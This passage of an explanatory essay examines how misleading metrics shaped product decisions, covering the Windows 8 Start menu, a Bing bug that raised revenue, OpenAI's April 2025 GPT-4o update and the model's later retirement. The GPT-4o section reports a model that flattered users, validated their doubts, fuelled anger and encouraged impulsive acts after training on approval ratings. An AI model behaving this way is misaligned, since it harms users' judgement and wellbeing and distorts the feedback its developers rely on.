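Windows 8 went on sale in October 2012 without the Start menu. A year later, Windows 8.1 restored a Start button, but it opened the new Start screen. In 2015, Windows 10 brought back a menu that combined the old list with tiles. These reversals suggest that many people missed the menu, but they don't show how many, or that usage data caused the original decision. Microsoft also wanted tablets and PCs to work in the same way, so it might have replaced the menu regardless of the figures.

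Marina Dukhon, a manager on the Windows team, defended the use of averages at the time. She was confident that aggregate data tended to give a realistic picture, and she said the figures were meant to inform the design, not dictate it. She argued that designing for the heaviest users would make Windows harder for everyone else. That is a reasonable argument for choosing a default, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft could not keep the old menu as an option.

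After the launch, Microsoft again cited usage data. In the company's *Windows 8 at 90 Days* (2013), the executive Tami Reller reported that people had used the test versions for 1.24 billion hours and that virtually everyone launched an app from the Start screen on their first day. But Windows 8 opened on that screen and had no Start menu to use instead, so the second figure would have been high even if most people disliked the change.

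Microsoft's main error was relying on a poor measure. A complete record of one person's clicks would show how rarely they opened the menu, but not how much they would miss it. Microsoft also erred by averaging home and business users together, but it noticed this and gave administrators more control over the new screen.

### Worse search results, higher revenue

During an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug gave some users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012) that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set long-term goals of increasing its share of web searches and its revenue per search. Anyone who judged the experiment by those goals would have concluded that the bug had improved the product.

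When the search results were bad, people made more queries because they had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked more relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money at first but loses customers to competitors over time.

They show what went wrong by splitting the total into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

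A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose someone normally has ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each, or 20 in all. If the results got worse, they might make 2.5 queries per session but have only nine sessions, for a total of 22.5. The total would rise by an eighth even though they used Bing less often.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend judging experiments mainly by sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often. The number of users isn't a useful measure, since the experiment's designers decide how many people see each version. Queries per session are ambiguous, because a rise may mean people are struggling and a fall may mean they have given up.

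Sessions per user can mislead too. Someone who fails to find an answer and tries again an hour later starts a new session, which counts as a satisfied user returning. The measure is still a clear improvement, because a user who gets bad results in every session has a reason to go elsewhere. But neither the measure nor this kind of experiment can show whether a better product attracts new users, so Kohavi and colleagues assume that it does.

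Unlike the other errors, this one came entirely from treating extra searches and ad clicks as signs of a better product, not from aggregation. Bing assigned users to the two versions at random and measured the averages correctly, so the bug really did cause the increase in queries and revenue. Individual records would have shown the same people searching more and clicking more ads.

No harm came of it, because the bug was obvious and nobody proposed to keep it. A change that made results slightly worse and raised revenue by 1% would be much harder to recognise, and a company that judged changes by queries and revenue might well adopt it.

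Kohavi and colleagues defend using experiments to make product decisions, but not relying on queries or revenue alone. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the figure they were meant to improve, so a company that trusted its designers' judgement instead would also often be wrong.

### A more agreeable ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. Automated evaluations had looked good, and A/B tests with a small number of users suggested that they liked the update. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the favourable figures, and it chose to launch.

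The update turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The tests missed this partly because people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. The testers did not specifically identify sycophancy either, since some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none of the checks OpenAI required before a launch measured it.

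The A/B tests were also not an independent check on the training, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs up and thumbs down and then used the same kind of ratings in the tests to help decide whether the new model was better. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval. OpenAI thinks ratings were only part of the cause. The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

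OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating of a single answer can't show whether someone who enjoys the first compliment will find the twentieth irritating or come to depend on the reassurance.

Small tests are also unlikely to detect rare harm. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in about eight of every 10,000 Claude conversations. If the rate in ChatGPT had been the same and people rated one conversation in 25, a test of 10,000 conversations would probably have included no ratings of the affected conversations.

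OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company called the launch "the wrong call" but defended the use of ratings. It argued that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and that its mistake was in how it interpreted the feedback. It promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also considered trying some updates first on people who volunteered to give feedback. Volunteers may notice problems that ratings miss, but they are unlikely to be typical users, so their approval would be weak evidence that an update suits everyone else.

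OpenAI also pointed out that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and it planned to let users choose among personalities. That would help where tastes differ, but it would not solve the main problem, because a person who enjoys flattery could choose the most flattering personality.

Ratings were a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted to know, because even a complete record of one person's ratings would show only what pleased them at the time. Aggregation may have added to the problem if most users liked the update and a minority suffered from it, but OpenAI's account doesn't break down the test results in a way that would show whether this happened.

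### Retiring GPT-4o

Nine months after the failed update, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and concluded that the vast majority of usage had shifted to GPT-5.2.

The share was so small partly because most people could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after complaints. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that it returned only for paying subscribers. *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) also notes that only subscribers had the menu for selecting a model. Free users who preferred GPT-4o therefore could not be counted in the 0.1%.

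Some paying users may also have lacked access to older models. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* (2026), a help page from after the retirement, says that organisations on these plans have to turn on that access, though this may not have been the case in January.

OpenAI didn't say which users the 0.1% was a share of. Fortune (2026) applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users, which gives about 100,000 people. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of those would be 700,000. The number would be far smaller if OpenAI had counted only subscribers. The table assumes, for illustration, that 5% of users could choose the model.

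| What the 0.1% is a share of | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Their share of those who could choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million daily users | 100,000 | 2% |
| 700 million weekly users | 700,000 | 2% |
| 5 million daily users who could choose it | 5,000 | 0.1% |

The same 0.1% could therefore mean 5,000 people or 700,000. OpenAI referred only to "users", which most naturally means all of them. In that case, if 5% of users could choose GPT-4o, about one in fifty of that group did so on a given day, which is still a small minority but twenty times the published share.

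As with the reasoning models, a daily figure leaves out people who chose GPT-4o less often. It also excludes anyone who liked GPT-4o but didn't look for it in a menu, because newer models were the default.

Some users protested strongly when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Fortune reports that they found GPT-5.2 less in tune with them, partly because new safeguards discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* describes people mourning AI partners and asking OpenAI to release GPT-4o for others to run.

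These protests are no better than the 0.1% as a measure of how many people cared. In August 2025, a Reddit user complained that GPT-4o, which they said had helped them through anxiety and depression, was gone, and the post received 10,000 upvotes. Those readers agreed or sympathised with the complaint, but the upvotes don't show how many of them relied on the model in the same way.

OpenAI gave other reasons for the retirement. It had restored GPT-4o partly to give subscribers more time to adapt their work. Since then, it had used their feedback to improve newer models' personality and creative help, and had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Retiring older models would also let it concentrate on the ones that most people use. The company acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o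 and other ChatGPT models* (2026) explains that business and education customers could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

Engadget also mentions several wrongful death lawsuits that refer specifically to GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them, so it's unclear whether they influenced its decision.

Retiring GPT-4o may well have been right. Running an old model takes computing capacity and staff time, and a small share of use is a good reason not to spend much on it. Some users' strong attachment doesn't prove otherwise. If GPT-4o was harming some of them by telling them what they wanted to hear, their attachment might be a reason to retire it, though it would also be a reason to do so carefully. Platformer had argued in August that people should get at least several months to move away from a model, and OpenAI gave them about two weeks.

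The 0.1% figure combined both kinds of error. It counted people who could not choose GPT-4o together with those who could, an aggregation error that OpenAI could have avoided by publishing a separate figure for subscribers. But even that figure would have been a poor measure of how much people lost when GPT-4o was retired, because someone who picked it out of habit and someone who relied on it every night would each have counted as one user.
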